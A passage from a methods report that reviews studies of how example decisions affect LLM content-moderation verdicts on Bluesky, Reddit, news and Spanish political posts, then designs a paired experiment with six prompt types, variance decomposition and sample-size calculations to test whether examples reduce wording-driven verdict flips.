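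| Group | People, bound by precedents | Models, bound by precedents | People, free to decide after reading the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, not targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 | No significant gain |
| Toxicity, targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 | No significant gain |
| Coronavirus (Reddit) | 23.3 | 23.9 | No significant gain |
| Games (Reddit) | 16.0 | 32.9 | No significant gain |
| AmItheAsshole (Reddit) | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) | 20.0 |

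The last column is the closest to ordinary few-shot prompting, because the decision-maker considers the cases but doesn't have to follow them. Using cases this way brought no reliable improvement in four of the five groups. The study had only 95 participants, 35 of them for the three Reddit communities, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers tested this condition only on people, because they couldn't fit all the retrieved cases into one prompt for the models.

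The gains for models also have more than one possible cause. A model given guidelines made a single decision, while a model given precedents answered a yes-or-no question about each of the 15 cases, and a program combined the answers. Combining many small judgments would reduce random errors even if precedents had no special value. The past cases also carried information that the guidelines lacked, such as how strict a community usually is.

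Chen and Zhang expect a shared set of precedents to make different decision-makers more consistent. This is plausible, but they measured accuracy and didn't ask the same person or model to judge a case in two wordings. Binding precedents do help an operator investigate a changed verdict, because the record shows which past cases the model accepted each time and therefore where the two decisions diverged.

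### New ways for a verdict to change

Every example decision can influence the verdict for reasons unrelated to the rule. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) summarizes several such effects found in early research on few-shot prompting. Reordering the same examples could change accuracy by up to 30 percent in some models. In several classification tasks, giving the examples random labels hardly reduced performance, which suggests that the models were learning the task's format and subject from the examples rather than how cases relate to their labels. If a current model treated the stunt examples that way, it would learn nothing from them about the threshold for danger.

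The balance of labels may matter too. If nine of ten examples end in "remove", a model could become more likely to remove posts in general. Operators usually collect examples from cases that caused trouble, so these examples can easily contain a much higher share of violations than ordinary traffic.

The risk to consistency depends on whether the examples are fixed. An operator who puts the same examples in every prompt makes one arbitrary choice for all users, comparable to choosing "remove" over "take down". If the software instead retrieves the most similar past cases for each post, every post gets its own set of examples. Replacing "jumped" with "leapt" changes the post's embedding, so the software may retrieve different examples, and the model then sees both new wording and new precedents.

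Chen and Zhang found a sign of this problem when they simulated retrieving fewer cases. With only one or three, accuracy became unpredictable, and for two groups it dropped at some small numbers of cases. The differences weren't statistically significant, but the researchers' explanation makes sense. A slight change in the ranking can push a relevant case off a short list.

A simple majority vote shows why retrieving more precedents helps. Suppose the software retrieves three, two with the verdict "allow" and one with "remove", and follows the majority. If a rewording of the post swaps one "allow" case for a "remove" case, the verdict changes. With 15 precedents, one swap can change the verdict only if the vote was 8 to 7. The most similar cases may still be the wrong ones, because embeddings capture subject and style as well as the facts that a rule depends on. For example, a post about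 jumping at low tide may closely resemble one about jumping at high tide.

### Policy text against past decisions on Bluesky

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* has the most detailed comparison of policy text and examples. It uses ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 Bluesky posts in four sets of 1,000: a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labeled as harmful, unlabeled posts that closely resemble those, and posts from verified organizations such as universities and news outlets. Two researchers labeled every post, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. The models could read both the text and the images.

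The full policy text was about 3,000 words long and contained definitions of the harm categories, Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules for applying the labels. Bluesky doesn't publish its human moderators' rules, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet to write most of the detailed rules, based on documentation for the commercial image classifier that Bluesky uses.

In the example condition, the models received past decisions by Bluesky's moderation service, with ten posts for each of nine harm categories and ten safe posts. The researchers chose the examples in three ways:

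- at random;
- by typicality, taking the posts closest to the average embedding of their category;
- by similarity, taking the posts most like the one under review.

To save space in the prompt, the researchers paired the examples with only the policy's category definitions, about 240 words, and left out its guidelines and detailed rules. The experiment therefore compares the full policy with a much shorter one plus examples, and can't show what happens when an operator adds examples to a full policy.

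The main result is that the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did about equally well on the random posts with the full policy (an F1 score of 0.60) and with typical examples (0.59). F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful posts that the model flags, and is high only when both are high. The published figures fit a sample with 24 harmful posts, so the counts behind the scores can be calculated.

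| Model and guidance | Harmful posts flagged, out of 24 | Harmless posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, typical examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, full policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, typical examples | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, full policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, typical examples | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |

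Gemini's two F1 scores differ by a single harmless post. GPT-5.6 Terra's are also nearly equal, but when it had examples it flagged 32 more posts, catching seven more harmful ones and wrongly flagging 25 more harmless ones. An operator who compared only the F1 scores would conclude that the choice of guidance hardly affects users, although it changed Terra's verdict on at least 32 of about 1,000 posts.

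On posts that Bluesky had labeled and on similar posts, these three models' F1 scores with examples were within 0.03 of their scores with the full policy. Several other open models, including the Qwen models, did worse with examples than with the full policy.

### Why similar examples led to more flags

Using the most similar past cases as examples gave the worst results. Ten models flagged an average of 13.6 percent of harmless random posts when given typical examples, 17.2 percent with randomly chosen ones and 28.7 percent with the most similar ones. False flags for rudeness rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with the most similar ones.

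The table shows how often four models flagged the random posts, of which reviewers considered fewer than 3 percent harmful. The last column shows the smallest share of posts whose verdicts must have changed to produce the difference.

| Model | Typical examples | Most similar examples | Verdicts changed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 28.1% | 55.1% | 27.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.1% | 49.2% | 26.1% |
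| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 20.9% | 38.9% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.8% | 33.2% | 11.4% |

These figures are the best evidence that the choice of examples can itself make verdicts inconsistent, because only the method of selecting examples changed. The posts, the category definitions and the source of the examples stayed the same. Qwen3.5 changed at least 11.4 percent of its verdicts on these posts when the examples changed, compared with 4 percent when only the level of policy detail changed. Gemini was much steadier and flagged less than 6 percent of the posts under all three methods.

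The researchers suspect that similar examples encouraged the weaker models to match words and images without checking whether a post met the definition. Their choice of examples may have made this worse, because all the safe ones came from verified organizations, whose posts seldom look like an ordinary user's. A harmless post with a swear word would therefore appear beside ten "rude" posts that also contained swear words, and beside safe posts from newsrooms and government agencies. Safe posts by ordinary users who swear would have been more informative.

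Harmful examples also outnumbered safe ones by nine to one overall. For the open models, the researchers split the task into three calls because the full set of examples was too long. Each call covered one group of harms and included ten safe examples and 20 to 40 harmful ones. A post counted as harmful if any call flagged it. If each call wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless posts, independently of the others, the three together would wrongly flag 14 percent of them. This may partly explain why open models flagged more posts with examples than with the full policy. It can't explain the difference between typical and similar examples, because the researchers used the same procedure for both.

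Some of the example decisions were probably also wrong. The human reviewers considered about one in six of the benchmark's Bluesky-labeled posts safe. The examples came from the same stream of decisions, so a model that followed them would copy some of the service's mistakes. Typical examples may avoid part of this problem, because a post near the center of its category is less likely to be doubtful. But they show little about where the threshold lies, which an operator needs to know for posts like the one about the harbor jump.

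### Agreement between models and between reviewers

When given typical examples, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 agreed closely on the posts that Bluesky had labeled (Gwet's AC1 of 0.82). When given the full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 reached 0.78 on the same posts. These figures are for different pairs of models, so they can't show whether examples increase agreement. Models agreed with each other more when given typical examples than when given random or similar ones, but this doesn't measure whether a single model is consistent.

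A comparison within one model is more useful. On the posts Bluesky had labeled, Gemma 4 gave the same label with the full policy as with typical examples 82.4 percent of the time. Many of the label changes were between neighboring categories, such as pornography and sexual cartoons, which might lead to the same action. But on 27 posts, Gemma answered "safe" with the policy and chose a harmful label with the examples. The human labels supported "safe" on 22 of them.

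Two of the researchers also reviewed posts on which Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had disagreed when both had the full policy, and each independently judged which model had made the better decision. Cohen's kappa between the reviewers was only 0.27, which the researchers call fair. One disputed post read, "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie." Gemma labeled it a threat, while Qwen labeled it a political opinion and left it alone. When one model answered "rude" and the other "safe", the reviewers agreed on the better decision in only 40 percent of cases.

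The models in that test had no example decisions, so the low kappa isn't evidence that examples fail. It does show that examples would be hard to write for the cases that need them most. An example decision about punching Nazis would show a model which reading to use, but somebody would first have to choose that reading. If two reviewers each wrote examples from their own preferences, the two sets would conflict on many such posts.

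Running the whole benchmark also cost more with examples. GPT-5.6 Terra cost about 2,000 dollars with typical examples and 63 dollars with the full policy, and Gemini cost 113 and 41 dollars. Gemini's provider blocked 11.4 percent of requests about the posts that Bluesky had labeled when the prompts contained examples, compared with at most 0.7 percent when they contained only policy text. The researchers suggest that explicit images among the examples triggered the provider's filter. An operator would get no verdict on a blocked request, even if the post under review was harmless.

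### Smaller experiments on news and political posts

Dwivedi and Soni tested whether more examples improve results. Five models sorted 200 news articles into four categories at temperature zero, using the same instruction with zero, one, two, three, five or eight examples. The table gives the published average F1 score over the four categories, after the researchers corrected an error in how they read Llama 3.3 70B's answers.

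| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were small enough to be chance. The Llama results changed far more and in no consistent direction, so the researchers conclude that no number of examples suits every model. However, they tested each number of examples with a single fixed set, so the effect of the number can't be separated from the effect of the content. With one example, the models saw only one of the four categories. The examples always appeared in order of category, so the experiment also can't show whether order matters.

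The drops for the two larger Llama models may not be errors of judgment either. The corrected program, as printed, looks for "Science" followed by "Technology", so it would still fail to read "Sci/Tech", although the paper says it handles this form. If a model gave that answer for every science article, one of the four categories would score zero, and an average of 0.9 would fall to about 0.68 even though the model's classifications hadn't changed. The paper's other figures can't rule this out. Some examples may therefore have changed how the models wrote their answers more than which category they chose, as happened when Maiti and Chowdhury reworded prompts.

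*Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (Valverde-Rebaza, Rendón and colleagues, 2026) examines texts that people find unclear. Three native speakers labeled 1,354 Spanish social media posts about the 2024 Mexican election as positive, negative or neutral. They agreed on 849 and disagreed on 505. GPT-4.1-mini and two small open models then classified the posts using the same instruction, with either no examples (zero-shot) or up to three per label. The table gives the F1 scores, with the zero-shot score first.

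| Model | All three people agreed | People disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.44 → 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.39 → 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.39 → 0.38 |

If examples clarified a vague task, F1 scores should rise most on the posts that people disagreed about. On those posts, F1 rose by 0.03 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.02 for DeepSeek, and fell slightly for Llama. But F1 compares answers with a label assumed to be correct, and that assumption is doubtful for such posts, so examples could have made the answers more consistent without raising F1.

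The researchers also had each model rewrite the 917 positive and negative posts to reverse their sentiment, then classify its own rewrites. This resembles a fact-changed variant, because the right answer should change. Adding examples changed F1 by between −0.04 and +0.02, and most of Llama's scores fell. Nobody checked the rewrites by hand, so a low score can mean that the model failed to reverse the sentiment or misclassified a successful reversal. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues also report a "flip rate", but theirs is the share of rewrites that achieved the intended reversal, so a high value is good.

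### Flips with and without examples

None of the experiments described here reworded a rule or a case without changing its meaning and then counted changed verdicts with and without examples in the prompt, so they don't show whether examples make a model less likely to change its verdict when only the wording changes. Chen and Zhang compared past cases with guidelines. ModerationBench compared policy text with examples and measured stability across levels of policy detail. Dwivedi and Soni kept the instruction fixed, and Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues rewrote posts to change the correct answer.

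ModerationBench comes closest to testing the effect of adding examples to an unchanged rule, because one of its prompts contains only the category definitions. Both typical examples and more detailed policy text improved F1 over that prompt, but the detailed text helped more consistently, especially among open models. However, F1 is a poor measure of whether verdicts flip, as GPT-5.6 Terra's two nearly equal scores show.

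Examples may also help with only part of the problem, because they are best suited to cases where the rule has several reasonable readings. The small judges that Weng and colleagues tested also changed their verdicts on clear cases. An example can't clarify a rule that is already clear. It might still make a model more certain of the right verdict, but it could just as well make the model more certain of the wrong one if the post is worded like the example but differs in the fact that matters.

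## How to test whether example decisions reduce inconsistency

A test needs to reword cases without changing their meaning and count how many verdicts change with and without examples in the prompt. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing result, an exploratory comparison in which a Qwen model picked the better of two answers on 152 tasks, using either six paraphrased prompts or six prompts that contained examples. The choice of prompt accounted for 0.34 percentage points of disagreement between verdicts with the paraphrases and 0.01 points with the examples. The order of the two answers accounted for 9.8 points with the paraphrases and 16.7 with the examples, so the model relied more on position when it saw examples. When four votes decided each task and a tie counted as no decision, accuracy was 6.4 points lower with examples.

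Picking an answer is different from applying a policy, but the result suggests that examples can reduce one kind of instability and increase another. A test that measures only one kind could therefore mislead an operator.

### Six prompts

Suppose a tester wants to know whether ten example decisions help a model apply the rule "Remove posts that encourage dangerous stunts." The tester gives the model each case with the rule and examples, and again with each of five other prompts. The last column shows what the tester learns by comparing each of those five with the rule plus examples.

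| Prompt | What it contains | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Rule plus examples | The rule and ten posts with their verdicts | |
| Rule alone | Only the rule | The whole effect of adding the examples |
| Rule plus neutral text | The rule and unrelated text as long as the examples | The effect of what the examples contain, apart from the longer prompt |
| Rule plus prose | The rule and a paragraph that draws the same distinctions without sample posts | The effect of showing the distinctions instead of stating them |
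| Examples alone | The ten posts and verdicts, with no rule | What the rule still contributes once the examples are there |
| Rule plus shuffled examples | The rule and the same ten posts, with some verdicts exchanged | Whether the model uses the link between each post and its verdict |

Text that looks irrelevant can still push verdicts one way, so choosing the neutral text takes some care. When Weng and colleagues added version numbers and committee notes to a policy, most of the verdicts that changed went from safe to unsafe. A few passages on unrelated subjects, such as train timetables or gardening, are a better choice, and the tester can rotate them so that no single passage determines the result.

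For the pier and cliff examples, the prose might read, "A jump of about 2 meters into deep water isn't dangerous, but a jump of 12 meters is. Telling readers that it is their turn counts as encouragement." To check that the prose carries the same information as the examples, two people who have seen only the rule and the prose label the ten example posts. If their labels don't match the verdicts in the examples, the prose leaves something out, and the comparison would unfairly favor the examples.

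With five "allow" and five "remove" examples, the tester makes the shuffled version by swapping two or three "allow" verdicts with the same number of "remove" verdicts, so that four or six of the ten are wrong. The posts and the number of each verdict stay the same. Reversing all ten would teach the model the opposite rule, which is a different test. The examples should not include reasons, because a reason such as "the water is too shallow" would contradict a swapped verdict. To test whether reasons help, the tester can run the rule plus examples again with reasons added.

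### Choosing the cases

The main test rewords only the case because one of the six prompts has no rule. An operator who mostly worries about policy edits can repeat the test under the other five prompts with equivalent rewrites of the rule.

Five people independently label each original post, using the rule without examples. A post is clear if all five agree and unclear if they split three to two. The tester reports posts with one dissenter as a separate group.

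The tester's own impression is a poor substitute for these labels. In *AMEL*, a study of model judges, Temkit (2026) labeled 63 items as clear or ambiguous, then had five outside annotators label them without seeing the original labels. All five agreed on only 41 percent of the items, and the majority moved ten from "ambiguous" to "clear".

Models can be much less consistent on borderline cases than on clear ones. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested whether models can tell which requirements an automated checker could verify, using fixed templates to put neutral wording around each requirement. Claude Opus contradicted its own label on 33 percent of borderline items and 5 percent of clear ones, and GPT-4o on 44 and 7 percent. An average over all the cases would mostly reflect how many borderline ones the tester had included. Templates are also worth copying for some of the rewrites, because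 no model writes them and the text of the case stays the same.

Each case family in the experiment has four texts. A clear family contains the original, an equivalent rewrite, a fact-changed variant and a rewrite of that variant. In an unclear family, people disagree about the original, so there is no agreed starting verdict for judging whether a decision changes correctly. The tester instead writes two variants, one that people agree should be allowed and one that they agree should be removed.

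| | Clear family | Unclear family |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The harbor jump at high tide | The harbor jump with no tide mentioned |
| Equivalent rewrite | "Leapt" for "jumped", at high tide | "Leapt" for "jumped", with no tide mentioned |
| Variant | The jump at low tide | The jump at high tide, which people allow |
| Other variant | The low-tide jump in other words | The jump at low tide, which people remove |

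These two families share posts, so a real experiment would use only one of them.

The examples have to come from a pool separate from the test cases, such as posts from an earlier month. The tester removes any example that nearly duplicates a test case or describes the same event, because a model could get that case right by copying. For each test case, the tester measures how similar the closest example is, usually by comparing embeddings, and reports results separately for the most similar third of cases, the middle third and the least similar third.

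If examples teach a model how to read the rule, flips should also become rarer on cases that look nothing like the examples. A model that copies the nearest example would improve mainly on similar cases, and it could make new errors there. For instance, the low-tide jump resembles a permitted jump from a pier at high tide, so a model that copied that verdict would leave a dangerous post up. The tester should therefore report both flips and responses to changed facts by how similar each case is to the examples.

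### Example sets, orders and reruns

Any one set of examples for a rule could happen to work well, so the tester draws 20 sets at random from a pool of about 200 posts on which two moderators independently reached the same verdict. Each set has five "allow" and five "remove" posts in random order.

Equal numbers of each verdict matter because models tend to continue a pattern of verdicts. Temkit had twelve models judge items after a series of earlier questions in the same conversation, where 90 percent of the earlier answers were the same. On average, this history moved the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points toward the more common answer. The effect was about twice as large on items where a model's answers had varied without any history, and five earlier questions shifted the answers as much as fifty. The earlier questions were full exchanges, so the effect may differ in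 size for labeled examples. Even balanced histories moved answers toward "no", so balanced examples don't guarantee a neutral prompt. Temkit's simplest remedy, judging each case in a new conversation, also applies to this experiment.

Both wordings of a post have to appear with the same examples in the same order, because otherwise a changed verdict might come from the examples. To measure how much the examples affect verdicts, the tester also has the model judge each post with a different set of examples, and once more with the first set in another order.

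Suppose the harbor post that doesn't mention the tide has the following chances of removal.

| Wording of the post | Example set 1 | Example set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jumped" | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| "Leapt" | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Average | 15% | 65% | 40% |

If the tester picks a wording and a set at random, runs the prompt, and then does the same again, the two verdicts disagree with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 percent. Feng and colleagues show how to divide such a figure into parts. For a model with two verdicts, each part is twice a variance:

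- rerun noise is the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*) over the four cells, or 33 points;
- the choice of example set is twice the variance of 15 and 65 percent, or 12.5 points;
- the wording is twice the variance of 30 and 50 percent, or 2 points;
- the remaining 0.5 points arise because the wording matters more with one set than with the other.

In this example, an operator would gain far more from choosing the examples carefully than from worrying about "jumped" and "leapt".

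With few runs, these parts are easy to get wrong. If the tester runs each prompt twice, the observed share of removals can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, so two wordings with the same underlying chance of removal will often look different. Feng and colleagues showed this by giving identical prompts different labels. With two runs per prompt, the simple calculation attributed 4.1 points of disagreement to the labels, which could have had no effect. Their correction, which compares only separate runs with each other, gave −0.5 points. Subtracting the average rerun noise of both wordings from the flip rate makes the same correction.

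Two runs per prompt are enough for the correction, and adding cases or example sets helps more than adding runs. Weng and colleagues found that doubling their runs from three to six changed the excess flip rates by at most 0.8 points. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports that three phrasings of an instruction are too few to estimate precisely how much phrasing matters, so three example sets are probably also too few.

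All the prompts should run in random order within one session, in case the provider updates the model, and at the temperature the operator uses. Half the prompts should list "allow" first and the other half "remove" first, since the order can affect the answer. The prompts for a post and its rewrite should list the two options in the same order.

### The main outcome and the checks on it

The main outcome is the excess flip rate for the rule plus examples minus the excess flip rate for the rule alone. A negative number means that rewording changes fewer verdicts when the model has examples.

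The raw flip rate can't be the main outcome, because examples might lower it by making a model's verdicts vary less between repeated calls, without making them depend less on wording. Similarly, when Feng and colleagues lowered the temperature of a Qwen model from 1 to 0, disagreement between repeated calls fell from 35 percent to less than 1 percent, but the variation due to the prompt's wording rose from 1.1 to 5.4 points. A measure that compared single calls under different wordings improved, which hid the increase.

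Suppose a post has a 45 percent chance of removal under one wording and 55 percent under another, and example decisions multiply the log-odds of removal by five. The chances become about 27 and 73 percent. Rerun noise falls from 50 to 39 percent, but the excess flip rate rises from 1 to 21 percentage points.

Examples could also lower the flip rate by making the model favor one verdict. If nine of the ten examples end in "remove", a model that had been removing half of all posts at random might start removing 90 percent of them at random. Its flip rate would drop from 50 to 18 percent, though its judgment had not improved. The excess flip rate, which is the main outcome, would correctly show no improvement because it would stay at zero.

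A lean toward one verdict can still make the main outcome misleading when the model does react to wording. Suppose a post has a 30 percent chance of removal when it uses the word "jumped" and a 70 percent chance when it uses "leapt", which gives an excess flip rate of 16 points. If the examples add 2 to the log-odds of "remove" for both versions, the chances become 76 and 95 percent, and the excess flip rate falls to 3.4 points. The wording still shifts the log-odds by as much as before, but that shift changes fewer verdicts when both chances are already high.

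The fact-changed variants reveal this, because a lean that hides the effect of wording also weakens the response to facts. If the same model removes the high-tide jump 30 percent of the time and the low-tide jump 70 percent of the time, its net correct change is 40 points. After the same push toward "remove", the chances of removal are again about 76 and 95 percent, and the net correct change falls to 18.5 points.

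For this reason, the tester has to report three more figures for every prompt:

- the net correct change on the fact-changed variants;
- accuracy on the clear cases;
- the share of posts that the model removes, next to the share that people remove.

Accuracy alone can hide a bias toward flagging or not flagging posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, GPT-5.6 Terra had nearly the same F1 score with examples as with a full policy, but it flagged many more posts with examples. Before running the experiment, the tester writes down how large a loss on each measure would outweigh a gain in consistency. For example, an operator might reject examples that reduce flips if they also lower net correct change by more than three points.

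### Analysis

Because every family goes through every prompt, the tester can calculate the difference between two prompts within each family and average the differences. This compares the prompts on the same mix of hard and easy posts. To get the confidence interval, a program resamples whole families, with all their texts and runs, and also resamples the 20 example sets. Resampling only the families would show how these particular sets work on new posts, but an operator who plans to write new examples needs to know how other sets are likely to work.

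A mixed-effects logistic model can estimate how much the example sets differ. Each row of data is a pair of verdicts, either on two wordings of a post or on the same wording twice:

log-odds of a flip = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × examples + *b*₂ × reworded + *b*₃ × (examples × reworded) + *b*₄ × unclear + family effect + example-set effect

"Examples" is 1 if the prompt contains the rule plus examples and 0 if it contains the rule alone. "Reworded" is 1 if the pair compares two wordings, and "unclear" is 1 if people disagreed about the original. The family effect is a random adjustment for each family that accounts for some posts being harder than others. The example-set effect is a random adjustment for each set and applies only to rows with examples. The coefficient *b*₃ shows whether rewording raises the odds of a flip by less when the model has examples. Weng and colleagues fitted a similar model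 without example sets, using a method that allows for repeated measurements of the same case.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats cases and prompt wordings as random factors because they are samples from many that researchers could have used. It treats the model as a fixed factor because researchers choose models on purpose and seldom want to generalize to all models. By that reasoning, example sets are also a random factor.

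The main result should be the difference in percentage points, with the logistic model as support, because an operator cares about the number of posts affected. The two measures can disagree. For instance, if example decisions cut the flip rate under rewording from 12 to 6 percent and rerun noise from 6 to 3 percent, the excess flip rate halves from 6 points to 3, but *b*₃ is almost zero because rewording still roughly doubles the odds of a flip.

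*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes that a test on 98 comparisons from only 7 items is too optimistic because it treats the comparisons as independent. The paper's mixed-effects model, which included a random adjustment for each item, also gave a narrower interval than a method that makes fewer assumptions. The paper attributes part of the difference to an approximation that performs poorly in small samples. If a mixed-effects model and resampling give different intervals, the wider one is safer.

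### How many families

Suppose rewording changes 12 percent of verdicts with the rule alone and 8 percent with the rule plus examples. For each family of cases, the tester records whether the verdict changed under each prompt.

| | Flips with examples | Doesn't flip with examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with the rule alone | 5% | 7% | 12% |
| Doesn't flip with the rule alone | 3% | 85% | 88% |
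| Total | 8% | 92% | 100% |

Families that flip under both prompts or neither show no difference between the prompts. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the other two groups, here 7 and 3 percent of families. Together these make up *s* = 0.10 of the total, and the difference between them is *d* = 0.04. The number of independent pairs is

*n* = (1.96 × √*s* + 0.84 × √(*s* − *d*²))² ÷ *d*²

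The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of this size. With the numbers above,

- 1.96 × √0.10 = 1.96 × 0.3162 = 0.620
- 0.84 × √(0.10 − 0.0016) = 0.84 × 0.3137 = 0.264
- (0.620 + 0.264)² ÷ 0.0016 = 0.781 ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 490

With 490 families, the tester would expect about 34 to flip only when the model is given the rule alone, and 15 to flip only when it is given the examples. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, (34 − 15)² ÷ 49 ≈ 7.4, which is well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 percent level.

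Pairing saves a lot of work. If the tester used different posts for the two prompts, they would need about 880 posts for each at the same flip rates. But the saving depends on the 5 percent of families that flip under both prompts. If only 2 percent did, 10 percent would flip only under the prompt without examples and 6 percent only under the prompt with them, and the tester would need about 780 families. A small pilot can estimate this overlap.

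Weng and colleagues calculated that about 185 cases were enough to detect an excess flip rate of 5 percentage points when rerun noise is 5 percent. That sample size is for testing whether rewording affects decisions at all. Testing whether examples change the size of that effect takes more cases, because the tester has to compare two uncertain flip rates.

#### Why several example sets raise the number

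The figure of 490 assumes independent pairs, but families that share an example set aren't independent, since a set that happens to work well lowers the flip rate for all of them. With a single set, adding families makes the estimate for that set more precise but gives no information about other sets. Messing makes the same point about prompts. In his formula, the variance from cases shrinks as researchers add cases, but the variance from prompt wording shrinks only as they add wordings. If they omit the wording variance, confidence intervals become less reliable as they add cases, because the intervals narrow around a value that still depends on the prompt.

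Suppose the true effect of the examples varies between sets with a standard deviation of 2 points, so that one typical set cuts flips by 6 points and another by 2. For *N* families divided evenly among *S* sets,

variance of the estimated effect = 0.0984 ÷ *N* + 0.02² ÷ *S*

where 0.0984 is the variance of the difference within one family. For 80 percent power, the total has to be no more than (0.04 ÷ 2.80)², or about 0.000204.

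| Example sets | Families needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 2 | About 24,000 |
| 5 | About 790 |
| 10 | About 600 |
| 20 | About 535 |
| No variation between sets | About 480 |

The last row is slightly below 490 because this formula is a little simpler than McNemar's. The numbers for two and five sets are also optimistic, because the formula assumes the variation between sets is known, but so few sets give only a rough estimate of it.

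Judging each post many times doesn't make up for having few posts. Temkit had 8,387 measurements from only 63 items, an average of 133 each. Adjusted for the similarity of measurements on the same item, they were equivalent to fewer than 900 independent measurements.

#### From raw flips to excess flips

The calculation so far covers raw flips. Subtracting rerun noise adds uncertainty, because the noise is also an estimate. Suppose noise is 4 percent with and without examples, and the tester estimates it by running both wordings twice under each prompt. If the noise is independent of the flips, the variance for one family rises from 0.0984 to 0.137, and the number of families needed rises from 490 to about 670, or about 740 with 20 example sets. A real experiment would use the same runs to estimate both flips and noise, which could change these numbers somewhat, so the best way to determine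 the sample size is a simulation based on pilot data.

A sensible plan is therefore to use 750 families, half clear and half unclear, and 20 example sets. Four of the six prompts depend on the example set. Each family goes through those four with two different sets and through the other two prompts once, which makes ten versions of the prompt. With four texts per family and two runs of each, that is 80 calls per family. Repeating the prompt that has the rule and examples, with the examples in another order, adds 8 calls per family, for a total of 66,000 calls per model. That is a large experiment, but Temkit made more than 84,000 calls.

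Each half of the sample can reliably detect only drops of about 5.5 points or more, so a smaller effect on unclear cases alone could go unnoticed. Detecting a difference in the effect between clear and unclear cases takes about four times as many families as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The tester should treat only the comparison between the rule alone and the rule plus examples as a main result. Giving all five comparisons equal status would mean testing each at the 1 percent level, which would raise the sample size required by McNemar's test from 490 to about 730 before the other adjustments.

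### Reading the results

The hypothesis is that example decisions make verdicts more consistent by helping the model apply the rule. Several results that appear to support it are better explained in other ways.

| Result | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|
| Excess flips fall compared with the rule alone and the neutral text, and the response to changed facts holds up | Supports it |
| The neutral text reduces excess flips as much as the examples do | Undercuts it, because a longer prompt is enough |
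| Shuffled examples reduce excess flips as much as correct ones | Undercuts it, because the model isn't learning from the verdicts |
| Excess flips fall, but so does the net correct change, and the share of removals shifts | Undercuts it, because a lean toward one verdict explains the drop |
| Raw flips fall, but excess flips don't | Undercuts it for rewording, although reruns have become more consistent |
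| The prose reduces excess flips as much as the examples do | Supports clarifying the rule, but not the use of examples in particular |
| Excess flips fall only on cases similar to an example | Leaves it open, because the model may be copying |
| Excess flips fall on average, but the effect varies widely between sets | Leaves it open for any new set of examples |
| No clear change, with a wide interval | Leaves it open |

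If prose reduces inconsistency as much as examples do, most operators would benefit, because a paragraph is shorter than ten examples, costs less to run, and is easier to publish and challenge. Examples would still have an advantage when nobody can put a distinction into words, but this test can't cover those cases because the tester couldn't write the matching prose.

The comparison with examples alone affects what an operator does next, though it doesn't determine whether the claim is true. If the examples work just as well without the rule, the model is probably relying on them instead of the rule that users can read. A post that breaks the rule in a way no example covers could then stay up. Results on the least similar third of the fact-changed variants would show whether this happens.

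Concluding that example decisions have no effect requires a narrow confidence interval as well as an estimate near zero. With 750 families, the 95 percent interval extends about 2.8 points in each direction, so an estimate of zero would still be compatible with a 2-point drop, which could matter on a large platform. Narrowing the interval to 1.5 points in each direction would take about 3,500 families. Weng and colleagues treated 5 points as the smallest difference that matters in practice. By that standard, 750 families would be enough to rule out an important effect.

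Testing with a second example set can also show that a verdict depends on which examples were chosen, which the excess flip rate can't. If a post gets one verdict under both wordings with set 1 and the opposite verdict under both with set 2, the excess flip rate is zero for each set, even though changing the set reversed the verdict. To test a system that picks examples for each post, the tester has to let the software choose again for each wording instead of holding the examples fixed.

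### What could go wrong

Rewrites that change a case's meaning are the most serious threat to this test, because some flips are then correct. If one rewrite in twenty reverses the right verdict, a perfect model has a flip rate of 5 percent. Examples that help the model understand the rule better could therefore raise the flip rate, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the examples had done harm.

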